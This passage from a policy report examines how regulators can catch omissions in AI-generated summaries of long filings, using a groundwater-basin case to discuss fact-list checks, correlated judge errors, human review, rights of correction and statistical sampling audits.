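Checking against the list of 62 facts flagged nearly every note, because even a good note leaves out minor details. Once the software graded facts by severity, false alarms became rare. Averaging the answers into a coverage score worked much worse. Complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, since one missing fact in about 38 barely changes an average. At the same rate of false alarms, flagging any missing critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as flagging notes with coverage scores below a threshold.

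These detection rates are still low. The long prompt in the last row caught 59% of the omissions graded critical, and the severity-graded list caught 40%. The list costs about ten times as much per note ($0.45 against under $0.05), but it identifies the missing fact. The prompt returns only a score, which is of little use for a 4,000-page filing because the reviewer still doesn't know where to look.

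When Fox and colleagues ran the checks on real notes from commercial products, the share of apparently complete notes that were flagged rose to 22% for the list and 44% for the prompt, so each regulator would have to set thresholds using its own documents. The severity-graded list also caught none of the 57 omissions in which the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under a different heading. If a summary put a high groundwater reading under "site maintenance", an official who read only the groundwater section could miss it, and the check would not flag the problem.

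A regulator can also write the list in advance. Experienced officers could draw up standing questions for each type of case. Software would answer them from the filing and again from the summary alone, and report any differences. The wording of the questions matters. Asking whether the basin has affected groundwater would again miss the omission, but asking "Which wells exceeded a limit, for which substance and by how much?" would reveal it, because only the appendix contains the answer.

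A statutory contents list is a useful starting point because it is public and comes from outside both the filing and the model. Checking a summary directly against the list, though, only shows whether the summary has something on each subject. The summary of the basin file would pass because it has a statement on groundwater. This check resembles G-Eval, a judge that scores a text on several general qualities and ranked only 57% of the omission pairs correctly. Officers would do better to turn each subject on the list into specific questions. Some of these don't need a language model, since an ordinary program can list every reading above its limit if the table is intact.

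Standing questions cover only what the people who wrote them anticipated. They might not cover whether this type of liner fails in hard frost, the subject of the hydrogeologist's letter. A list extracted from the filing could include that point, so it makes sense to use both.

### Does a second model give independent assurance?

Suppliers may argue that a second model from another company makes a check much safer. Suppose each of two judges misses 30% of omissions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same omission only 9% of the time. But if each misses a share p and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

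p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.56, this comes to about 21%, so the second judge removes less than a third of the misses.

The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had model judges choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues convert correlations into an effective number of judges:

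effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The result is 1.4 for those three judges and 3.5 for ten judges based on smaller open models, with an average correlation of 0.21. It measures how much independent information the votes contain, and does not directly predict a majority vote's accuracy.

Using models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more of their errors, but among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the error correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within one. Both studies found that more accurate models had more errors in common. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. But a mixed panel of eleven judges was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, slightly less often than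 the three leading models alone (93.3%), because the small models make more mistakes.

Even a different type of judge can repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster at grading against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length.

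None of these three studies measured omissions, so the correlation between a regulator's two judges could be higher or lower than 0.56. A regulator can estimate it by having officers read a few past filings in full, list what the summaries omitted, and count how many omissions each judge misses and how many both miss. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure both accuracy and shared mistakes.

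Changing the input or the method may help more than changing the supplier. As with repeated summaries, using a second extraction program would remove one shared cause of error. A simple search for readings above their limits has different weaknesses from a language model.

### Checking the basin file

Suppose the regulator runs a fact-list check on the basin file. Software reads all 12,000 passages, with table headings attached, and lists the facts in each without using the summary. One fact, from the appendix, is that chloride reached 410 milligrams per litre at a well just downhill of the existing basin, against a limit of 250. A model judge then grades each fact using the regulator's written rubric, which classes any reading above a limit near the basin as critical. Finally, a model judge checks the summary for the chloride reading, finds only that the consultants reported no effect on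 groundwater, and marks the reading as absent. The official gets a flag with the table row attached.

Small changes to this process would make it miss the chloride reading. If the extraction software separated the row from its headings, the list would contain no fact about chloride, only a well name and two numbers. If the regulator graded salience with a model trained on past officers' reports, the row might rank too low to reach the coverage check. OmitEHR's 100 sentences were about 17% of a typical admission. The same share of the basin file is about 2,070 passages, so a row ranked 5,000th would be left out. If the last step checked only whether the summary addresses groundwater quality, the summary would pass without the reading.

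The official also has to deal with false alarms. The ten omitted material facts are among the 10,500 passages that the summary didn't use. Suppose the check catches seven of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 10,490 passages. The official then has to read 217 flagged passages, 210 of them false alarms. That is about 72 pages, or an afternoon's work, and the chloride row should be near the top if the software lists critical facts first. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, closer to what Fox and colleagues found on real notes, the official would have about 2,100 flagged passages to read, or some 700 pages. In either case, the check misses three material facts, and the official can't tell that from the flags.

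## Whether officers, applicants and objectors notice omissions

If an automatic check catches seven of the ten omissions in the basin summary, someone still has to find the other three. Green and colleagues write of PlanAI that "the final say is always with humans". This protects against omissions only if those humans can notice them, and there is a simple argument that an official who relies on a summary cannot:

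1. To notice that a summary omits a fact, a reader has to know that the source contains it.
2. A reader who has not read the source doesn't know what it contains.
3. A summary saves a reader time only if the source goes unread.
4. Therefore a reader who has saved time by using the summary can't notice what it omits, and can't vouch that it is complete.

Experienced readers can notice some omissions because they know what a source ought to contain. The physicians in Kahl and colleagues' study reported missing information 46 times, though nobody counted the omissions they overlooked. An officer who had handled twenty waste basins would ask questions if a summary didn't mention groundwater. But experience helps more with noticing a missing subject than a missing fact about a subject the summary covers. The basin summary does mention groundwater, and an officer would expect the consultants at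 a well-run site to find no effect on it, so they may not notice that a fact is missing.

The second premise is true of most officials, but the company that submitted the filing and the residents who wrote letters already know parts of the filing. They can check how a summary covers those parts without reading anything new.

The third premise fails when a summary saves officers writing rather than reading. Green and colleagues report that planning officers spent 65 hours processing, summarising and responding to comments for three consultations in January 2025, including 18.5 hours on summarising. PlanAI wrote its summaries in 16 minutes. Officers could still read every comment, check the summaries, and save some of those 18.5 hours. Most of the work on the basin file, however, is reading.

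An official can also read part of the source. Reading 400 of the 4,000 pages saves 90% of the reading time and lets the official vouch for how the summary treats those pages. So the argument supports the narrower conclusion that readers can vouch only for what they have read and what they can validly infer about the rest.

### Links from the summary to the source

Many AI tools link each statement to its source passage. These links work well against fabrications. An official who follows the link for the invented date of the liner inspection will find that the date isn't in the passage. But an omitted fact, as Karkehabadi and colleagues point out, leaves nothing in the output to verify, so it has no link. An official who followed every link in the basin summary would see the 1,500 passages that the summary used but not the other 10,500, which include the chloride row. The link for the groundwater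 statement leads to the consultants' own sentence, which would only reassure the official.

Readers may not follow the links anyway. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users and found that most verify answers at least some of the time, but selectively. It also cites earlier studies in which people often left links unopened, and in which the presence of sources made people more confident. One interviewee took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. An official could make the same assumption about a page full of links.

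Reversing the links might help. If the tool displayed the filing and shaded every passage used in the summary, the official could see that nothing came from a particular appendix. The display would show that a whole set of monitoring tables had been left out, but it wouldn't distinguish the chloride row from the other unshaded passages.

### How well people check AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research on this bias before testing language models for it, and reports that it causes people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the system didn't flag. An official who approved the basin because the summary didn't mention chloride would be making the second mistake. Much of the evidence, though, concerns people following wrong advice.

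*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists deferred to the system even though they had the complete mammograms in front of them.

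Effort also affects whether people correct AI errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Searching a long filing for a missing fact takes far more work than correcting a label.

Other studies found less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both US military academy cadets and members of the general public rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, and the evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks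 like those in their own jobs. Planning officers may therefore defer less than many experiments suggest. But distrust is of limited use against omissions, because a sceptical officer can spot a doubtful statement in the summary but has to open the filing to find a missing fact.

The order in which people read a summary and its sources also matters. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people read descriptions of four Amazon products. After each description, they read an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. The researchers varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative. On a five-point scale, opinions moved towards the AI summary by about 0.9 points when people read it first and 0.4 when they read it second. The reviews had a similar influence in either position, so people who had started with the summary still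 changed their minds when the reviews contradicted it. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. Four short reviews are much easier to read than a filing, but the result suggests that officials should read some of the original documents before the summary.

### How many omissions people find

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how many omissions experts find when they have the source open. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, carried out 75 reviews of AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays. In the 38 unassisted reviews, they highlighted an average of 50.4% of the omissions on a reference list and removed or rewrote 47% of the fabricated sentences. One clinician found 70% of the omissions and another only 20%. Some of this variation may reflect different views of what matters. GPT-5 drew up the list, and only about 15% of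 the sentences the clinicians highlighted were on it.

The evidence that people overlook missing information more easily than false statements is weak. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) raises this possibility. Bedi and colleagues' figures for omissions and fabrications are similar, though highlighting and rewriting are different tasks. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The human detection rates they collected from published studies range from about 25% to 92%. In the one study where physicians had no source document, they caught only a quarter to a third of the planted omissions.

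People may therefore be no worse at spotting omissions than false statements when the source is short and open beside them. Filings are harder to check because they are much longer. Bedi and colleagues' clinicians took 8.4 seconds per source sentence without assistance. At that pace, if the basin file has 100,000 sentences of 20 words each, an official would need about 233 hours, or six working weeks, to check it. At a detection rate of 50%, the official would find five of the ten omitted material facts.

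Researchers have tried to raise detection rates by having a model point out possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries of short texts. People found about 50% more flaws when they had the critiques. In 2024 OpenAI applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. People who used it wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself.

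Bedi and colleagues tested similar help for omissions in the other 37 reviews, where their software highlighted source sentences that the summary seemed to have left out. Between them, the software and the clinicians picked out 79.0% of the omissions, and reviews took no longer than before. The clinicians' own detection rate rose to 60.3%, but with so few reviews this could be chance. Clinicians highlighted only about half of the sentences that the software had flagged. When a model re-examined 70 of the edited summaries, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points, whether or not the clinician had seen flags. So the flags brought more omissions to the clinicians' attention, but there is no sign that they made the final summaries more complete. A regulator that uses such flags should require officers to record what they did about each one.

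### Asking the people who wrote the submissions

The author of a submission can check a summary of it in a few minutes. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning emails its summaries to the people and groups who commented, who can challenge them or ask for changes. The respondent who complained about the hospital section would probably have noticed at once that PlanAI had left the complaint out.

Letting people check their own summaries works only if they know they can. *Public and Stakeholder Consultation on the use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, by Green, Lord and colleagues, describes two focus groups from January 2025, one with 10 members of the public and one with 14 people from organisations such as residents' associations, planning agents and Historic England. Many participants suggested that checking and signing off their own summary might reassure them. Most didn't know that officers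 were already sending out summaries for checking. One suggested that officers check every AI summary, but Green and colleagues note that this might defeat the purpose of saving time.

A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the summaries are complete. If a fifth of submitters read the summary, and half of those would notice and report a missing point, nine in ten omissions would go unreported.

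Submitters also check only the summary of their own words. They won't find points lost in merging unless the council asks them to check the merged report too. They have no reason to correct an omission that suits them. For example, the company won't complain that the summary left out the chloride reading, even though it is in the company's own appendix.

Asylum applicants in Britain have a strong incentive to correct summaries of their interviews, but they don't get the chance. The Home Office extended its summary tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the Home Office still doesn't tell applicants when AI has summarised their case, and its experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Denying applicants the chance to correct inaccurate summaries could breach data protection law,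 according to a legal opinion that the group commissioned. An interview summary is short enough for applicants to check, though many would need a translation.

### When rivalry brings out the facts

The company's opponents do have a reason to point out the chloride reading. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this kind of rivalry in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, parties who know the facts try to influence a decision-maker who can verify whatever they report, so they can withhold facts but can't lie.

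One party may be enough to bring out the information if the decision-maker is sceptical. Suppose the official knows that the company has measured chloride at a certain well. A company with a low reading would report it, so the official can take silence as a sign of a high one. A company with a middling reading then reports it too, because otherwise the official would assume something worse. The same reasoning applies to higher readings, so only a company with the worst possible reading has nothing to gain by disclosing it. This requires the official to know what the company could have reported and which decision it wants.

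Milgrom and Roberts show that an official who takes reports at face value can still reach the decision they would make with all the facts, provided that the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Interests are opposed in this way when, whenever the official is about to decide differently, at least one informed party prefers the full-information decision and so will disclose facts that lead to it.

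In the basin case, the official would approve the enlargement after reading only the consultants' conclusion. The neighbours prefer an investigation, so they point out the chloride reading, which raises the estimated chance of a leak to 60%. The company replies that its dye test found no leak. If the test is sensitive, the chance falls to about 7%, and the official approves the enlargement knowing both facts.

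If an AI summary gives no chloride figure, a sceptical official can't infer that the figure is high, because software has no interest in hiding a bad reading. For scepticism to work, the official has to question the company directly, for instance by requiring it to list every reading above a limit and confirm that the list is complete.

Rivalry between parties can also fail to expose an omission, because the neighbours can't point out a reading they don't know about. At two minutes a page, the basin file takes 133 hours to read, or nearly 17 eight-hour days, which few residents could manage during a 30-day consultation. If they use their own AI summary instead, it may omit the same row for the same reasons. Deadlines also limit what people can do after a summary appears. In Greater Cambridge, an objector had 13 days between the publication of the revised plan and the cabinet meeting to find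 an omission and persuade someone to correct it.

Many cases have no organised objector, like the builders' merchant's site in Cambridge that attracted one comment. Some data in a drug application are confidential, so patients and rival companies can't point out a result they have never seen. The parties who take part may also all want the same outcome. If the company and its neighbours both want the jobs, neither will mention the chloride reading, even if it matters to people who draw water from the same aquifer several miles away.

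### Designs that a regulator could use

An official could read selected parts of the filing before opening the summary, list the material facts in them, and then check which ones the summary conveys. *First Impressions* supports this order, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. In the basin file, the monitoring tables and the letters from expert bodies might come to 200 pages, which would take just under seven hours at two minutes a page. This would probably catch the chloride reading, but it would miss facts where the official didn't think to look. A second official who read the same pages separately would catch some of the first one's oversights, and comparing their lists would help estimate how much both had missed.

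Another option is to replace the merged summary with one summary of the case for approval and one of the case for refusal, each written from the whole filing. The chloride reading, which is easily lost among many repetitions of the consultants' conclusion in a merged summary, would be a main point in the case for refusal. Each side could check the summary of its own case and reply to the other side's. The main risk is false balance. If the liner cracked in 11 of 12 frost tests, two summaries of equal length could make its reliability look like an open question, so each would have to give the full count of tests. Without an active objector, nobody outside the regulator would check the case for refusal.

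A right of correction would take less official time. The regulator would publish the draft summary and invite anyone to name up to three material facts that it omits, with page references. The official could check each claim by reading the cited passage. If 100 people each cited three passages, the official would have 300 passages to read, or about 100 pages. The limit would stop people from resubmitting their whole objection. Corrections made before the decision could also help in court, since English judges ask whether anyone corrected a misleading officer's report before councillors voted.

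If active objectors have access to the filing, a right of correction is probably the best of these designs to start with, because it draws on people who already know parts of the source. It would do little for a site that nobody has objected to, or for confidential trial data. In those cases, the regulator could appoint one of its own officials as the objector, to read the underlying data before seeing the summary and then argue against approval.

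## How to design a sampling audit

Automatic flags, careful readers and rival parties can all reveal omissions, but they don't show how many remain. Random sampling can put an upper limit on that number. A regulator could use it to measure how often its AI system produces incomplete summaries. Sampling works much less well for certifying that a single summary, such as that of the basin file, is complete, because a sample can miss a few material facts among thousands of passages.

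### Sampling the passages that a summary didn't use

The elusion test comes from legal document review. Parties to an American lawsuit often have to find the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands or millions, and many use software to do it. Lawyers then read a random sample of the documents nobody reviewed to estimate elusion, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

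The sample has to come from the parts of the filings that the summary left out. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of American public companies, warns that auditors cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor might sample shipping documents. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves more generally that however many selected items an auditor checks, every excluded item could still be relevant.

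Suppose an official reads 300 randomly chosen passages from the 10,500 that the basin summary didn't use. This is about 100 pages, and takes a little over three hours at two minutes a page. None of the passages is material. If a share p of the unused passages were material, the chance of this result would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes a clean sample of n passages only 5% likely:

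(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, p is 0.99%. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. This gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 passages, the bound is 1%, or roughly 100 of the 10,500. The exact figure is 102, which accounts for the official never reading the same passage twice.

The basin summary actually omits ten material facts, but a sample of 300 would miss all ten about 75% of the time. A clean sample is also weak evidence of good coverage. The summary conveys 30 material facts, so if a clean sample is consistent with as many as 102 omissions, coverage could be as low as 30/132, or 23%.

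If the summary omits only a few material facts, the official has to read much more to have a good chance of finding any. When k of the N unused passages are material, a random sample of n passages misses them all with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵏ. To keep that probability to 5%, the official has to read n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)) passages.

| Omitted material facts | Passages to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Approximate pages |
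|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,700 | 900 |
| 5 | 4,700 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 9,975 | 3,300 |

A cleverer search can't avoid this cost without making assumptions about where the omissions are. Let δ be the accepted risk of passing a summary that omits m or more material passages, and β the risk of failing a summary that omits none. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, when nothing is missing, any valid audit must read on average at least

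(1 − β − δ) × N/m

unused passages, even if the auditor chooses each passage in the light of the previous ones. With N = 10,500, m = 1, δ = 5% and β = 0, the minimum is 9,975, the same as for simple random sampling. So certifying that a summary omits nothing means reading nearly all of the unused material.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* describes legal reviewers' "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. In the basin file, two percent of the unused passages is 210. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that samples of 385 or even 2,400 may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. The same is true of a filing. If the summary had lost a set of appendices containing 500 material passages, a sample of 300 would almost certainly include some of them.

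### Omissions that an elusion test can't find

A summary can use a passage and still omit the material part of it. The basin summary might use the passage about the new liner but leave out the condition that the company must first drain the ground. An elusion test can't find this omission because it samples only passages the summary didn't use.

Lawyers have found the same weakness. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, who works for an e-discovery company, describes a study by the law firm Redgrave. An elusion sample, which is drawn only from the documents the software discards, implied that one review had found 100% of the relevant documents. When an expert marked a random sample of the whole collection, the figure was 64%. The elusion sample missed relevant documents that contract lawyers had read and wrongly marked irrelevant, because the software had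 never discarded them.

Forrest reports that American judges in litigation over Uber and over insulin prices rejected proposals to rely on elusion samples alone. The judges required samples from the documents that reviewers had accepted, those they had rejected and those nobody had reviewed. But an opponent may find it hard to obtain the results. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) describes a case where the plaintiffs asked LinkedIn for the elusion estimates from its AI review. The judge denied the request, partly because the plaintiffs hadn't shown a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. Objectors to a permit could be in a similar position, so a regulator that wants public confidence should commit to publishing its audit results.

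An audit of a summary samples the passages the summary used as well as those it didn't, and checks whether the summary conveys what is material in each. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recommends a single sample across the full collection when a review combines several methods. A single sample suits AI summaries because they can lose facts in extraction, retrieval, writing and merging.

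Text that the software failed to extract isn't in either pool. For example, an AI tool converted the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British standard on audit sampling, from a PDF to a web page. A notice warns that no human has verified the web version and that it may contain omissions. The web version breaks off in the table in Appendix 2 and lacks Appendices 3 and 4, although the main text refers to both. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish edition, lists all four appendices, the last of which covers how to select a sample. Nobody could find the missing appendices by sampling passages from the web version. An auditor should therefore draw page numbers from the original filing instead of passages from the system's database.

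### Sampling whole summaries

To audit the system, the regulator picks 300 summaries at random from a year's output. For each one, an officer reads the whole filing, lists its critical facts and checks whether the summary conveys them. A summary fails if it omits any of these facts.

If none of the 300 fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the system's failure rate. If three fail, the best estimate is 1%, and the upper bound is the value of p at which three or fewer failures would be only 5% likely:

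Σ C(300, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0, 1, 2, 3

This gives 2.6%, which statisticians call a Clopper–Pearson bound. Relativity, which makes a widely used AI tool for legal review, uses the same method for its confidence intervals. Auditors reason similarly. Under AS 2315, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a company's financial controls may be satisfied by 60 items with no failures, but not by 60 items with two. By the rule of three, the bound after a clean sample of 60 is 3/60, or 5%.

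Reading 300 filings is far more work than reading 300 passages, but the result covers all the summaries the system produced that year, though it doesn't show whether any particular one is complete. A failure rate below 1% across all filings is weak evidence about the basin file, which is much longer than most and may be much harder to summarise.

The time a sampling audit takes depends on the length of the filings. An officer can read a 30-page application in an hour, but the basin file takes 133 hours, and 300 filings of that length would take about 40,000. The audit is therefore practical for the short and medium-length filings that make up most of a regulator's work, but the largest ones need a different approach.

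### The number sampled matters more than the percentage

Officials often describe a sample as a percentage of the total, which is a poor guide to how precise the result is. Each randomly chosen summary gives nearly the same amount of information about the failure rate, however many summaries there are in total. AS 2315 states that population size has virtually no effect on the required sample size unless the population is very small.

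| Summaries in the year | Sample | Share sampled | Upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 9.3% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 0.97% |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.03% | 0.99% |

A rule that officers must check 3% of summaries would be too weak for a small authority and wasteful for a national one. If a sample of 203 summaries, the size the Home Office used for its asylum summaries, contained no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.5% whether the department had produced 10,000 summaries or a million.

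### Random selection and a fixed definition of failure

A large sample doesn't help if it is badly chosen. Suppose 10% of a regulator's filings are complex and the system fails on a fifth of those but never on routine ones, so its overall failure rate is 2%. An officer who picks 300 filings that look quick to read may pick only routine ones, find no failures and report an upper bound of 1%. Picking 3,000 the same way would make the bound look more precise without correcting the error. A random sample of 300 would contain no failures in only about one audit in 400.

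The definition of failure can change the result even more. Suppose each filing has 40 material facts, one of them critical, and a system has an independent 95% chance of conveying each fact. If omitting any material fact counts as failure, 87% of summaries fail, but if only omitting the critical fact counts, 5% do. A regulator that chose the definition after seeing the results could make the same system look terrible or fairly good.

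Even with an agreed definition, people apply it differently. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the Redgrave study. An expert had marked a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. An AI tool had found 87.7% of the 73 (95% interval 77.9% to 94.2%), and a team of contract lawyers using older software had found 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%). The difference essentially disappeared when Cormack and Grossman compared the two methods on the same task. In the original comparison, the lawyers' process included a human filter that the AI's didn't, and the lawyers judged relevance differently from the expert. They rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those they accepted.

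Overlap between two reviewers is the number of documents both marked relevant divided by the number that at least one did. In earlier measurements, overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. When one expert later repeated his own judgements, the overlap was much higher, at 0.60 to 0.81. A regulator therefore needs a written rubric with worked examples, and should use the same readers when it compares two systems.

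The readers must also be independent of the process they are checking. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) point out that parties in litigation often use the same review decisions to train a system, validate it and decide when it stops, which makes the validation meaningless. An officer who has already relied on a summary shouldn't audit it.

Finally, the regulator has to decide in advance how many samples it will take. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of producing a clean sample of 300, meaning one with no failures. A supplier that took ten such samples and reported only the best would have a 40% chance of reporting a clean one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require auditors to fix both the system and the audit rule before they see any results. If the supplier uses the failures to improve the system, it needs a fresh sample to certify the new version. A regulator can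 account for testing several systems by making each sample larger. If it tested ten systems and wanted 95% confidence that every one it certified fails less than 1% of the time, it would need a clean sample of 528 for each instead of 299.

### Sampling more heavily where the stakes are high

Auditors often divide a population into groups, called strata, and sample more from those where errors would matter most. Under AS 2315, if they judge that no sampling risk is acceptable for certain items, they examine each of those items instead of sampling them.

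Suppose 600 of the unused passages in the basin file are in the monitoring tables and letters from expert bodies. An official could read all 600 in just under seven hours, and then sample 300 of the other 9,900. If none of the 300 is material, the upper bound on material passages among those 9,900 is still close to 100, so the overall figure has hardly improved. But the official is certain to read the chloride row, which a simple random sample of 300 would include only 3% of the time.

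Stratifying also helps with whole summaries. Suppose a regulator receives 2,700 routine applications a year and 300 complex ones. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 30 complex applications. If none of those 30 summaries failed, the system could still be failing on 9.5% of complex applications. The regulator could sample 150 from each group instead, and combine the results with a formula from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari:

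overall bound = Σ (stratum's share of the total × upper bound for the stratum)

The 5% risk of error has to cover both bounds, so each is allowed 2.5%. With no failures in either stratum, the bound for each is 2.4%, and so is the overall bound. This is looser than the 1% from a simple random sample with no failures, but the regulator has learned far more about the applications where omissions do the most damage. An auditor can apply a stratum's results only to that stratum, so finding no failures among routine applications would provide no evidence about complex ones.

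### Seeded facts

An ordinary audit may find too few critical omissions to show what causes them. A regulator can create test cases by inserting a known material fact into a copy of an old filing and checking whether the summary includes it. If the regulator tests 50 copies, each with one inserted fact, and the summaries include 45 of those facts, the estimated reporting rate is 90%, with a 95% lower confidence bound of about 80%.

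The seeded facts have to resemble the facts that systems tend to miss. A sentence in the main report stating that chloride exceeded the limit would be much easier to catch than a row in a scanned table. The regulator should vary the format and location of the seeded facts and record which kinds the summaries omit. It should also spread the facts across separate copies, because 50 facts in one filing would be subject to the same extraction errors. Test copies should be kept away from live cases, where an invented reading could influence a real decision.

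Seeding can also test the checkers. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers deliberately introduced errors into data they had extracted from studies, then asked a model to review the data. The model found few of the errors, though it gave confident feedback with page numbers.

The regulator can test human auditors by mixing seeded passages into the sample they read. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to use the result. If auditors recognise at least a share s of material passages, the regulator divides its upper bound by s. With s = 80%, the bound from 300 clean passages rises from 1% to about 1.25%. With s = 50%, it doubles to 2%. Unassisted clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study found close to 50% of omissions.

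### Two independent readers

Comparing two readers' lists gives an estimate of how many items both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose two officers separately read the basin file and list its material facts. One finds 24 and the other finds 20, with 16 on both lists. The second officer found 16 of the first officer's 24 facts, or two-thirds. If the second officer also found two-thirds of all the material facts, 20 is two-thirds of the total, so the total is 30. In general,

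estimated total = (first reader's count × second reader's count) ÷ number found by both

or 24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30. The officers found 28 different facts between them, so the formula suggests that they both missed about two.

The basin file actually has 40 material facts. The estimate would fall short like this if ten of them were in appendix tables that neither officer opened. The formula assumes that one reader missing a fact doesn't make the other more likely to miss it. In practice both readers tend to miss the same obscure facts, so the method usually underestimates the total. If the officers mostly read different halves of the file, however, their lists would hardly overlap and the estimate would be far too high.

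The regulator can reduce these problems by having both officers read the same pages, in different orders and without discussing them. Even then, it should treat the estimate as a likely minimum. If the officers miss many facts between them, the regulator should use better readers or a clearer rubric before enlarging the sample.

A blind second reader is also useful for checking a model's decisions. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated code, used a language model to screen papers by title and abstract. An engineer who couldn't see the model's decisions recoded a random sample of 322 papers and included 53. The model had excluded two of those 53, an error rate of 3.8%, but the 95% upper bound is about 11% because so few papers in the sample were relevant. An audit of rare facts therefore needs a much larger sample to include enough of them for a precise estimate.

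### Combining model marks with human ones

A model judge can mark every summary cheaply but makes mistakes, whereas officers can mark only a few. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The model marks all the summaries, officers mark a random sample, and the sample corrects the model's average error. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass,

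estimated failure rate = model's average mark on all summaries + average of (officer's mark − model's mark) on the sample

Suppose the model flags 100 of 3,000 summaries, or 3.3%. Officers read the filings for 300 of the 3,000 and find nine failures. The model flagged eight of those nine, plus two summaries that the officers passed, for a total of 10. The correction is (9 − 10)/300, or −0.3 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 3.0%.

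The officers' marks alone would also give 9/300, or 3.0%, but their standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) would be larger, at √(0.03 × 0.97/300), or about 1.0 percentage point. Because the model has marked every summary, the only uncertainty in the combined estimate is how often the model and the officers disagree. They disagreed on three of the 300, so the combined estimate's standard error is about √(0.01/300), or 0.6 points. Without the model, the officers would have to read nearly 900 filings to get a standard error that small.

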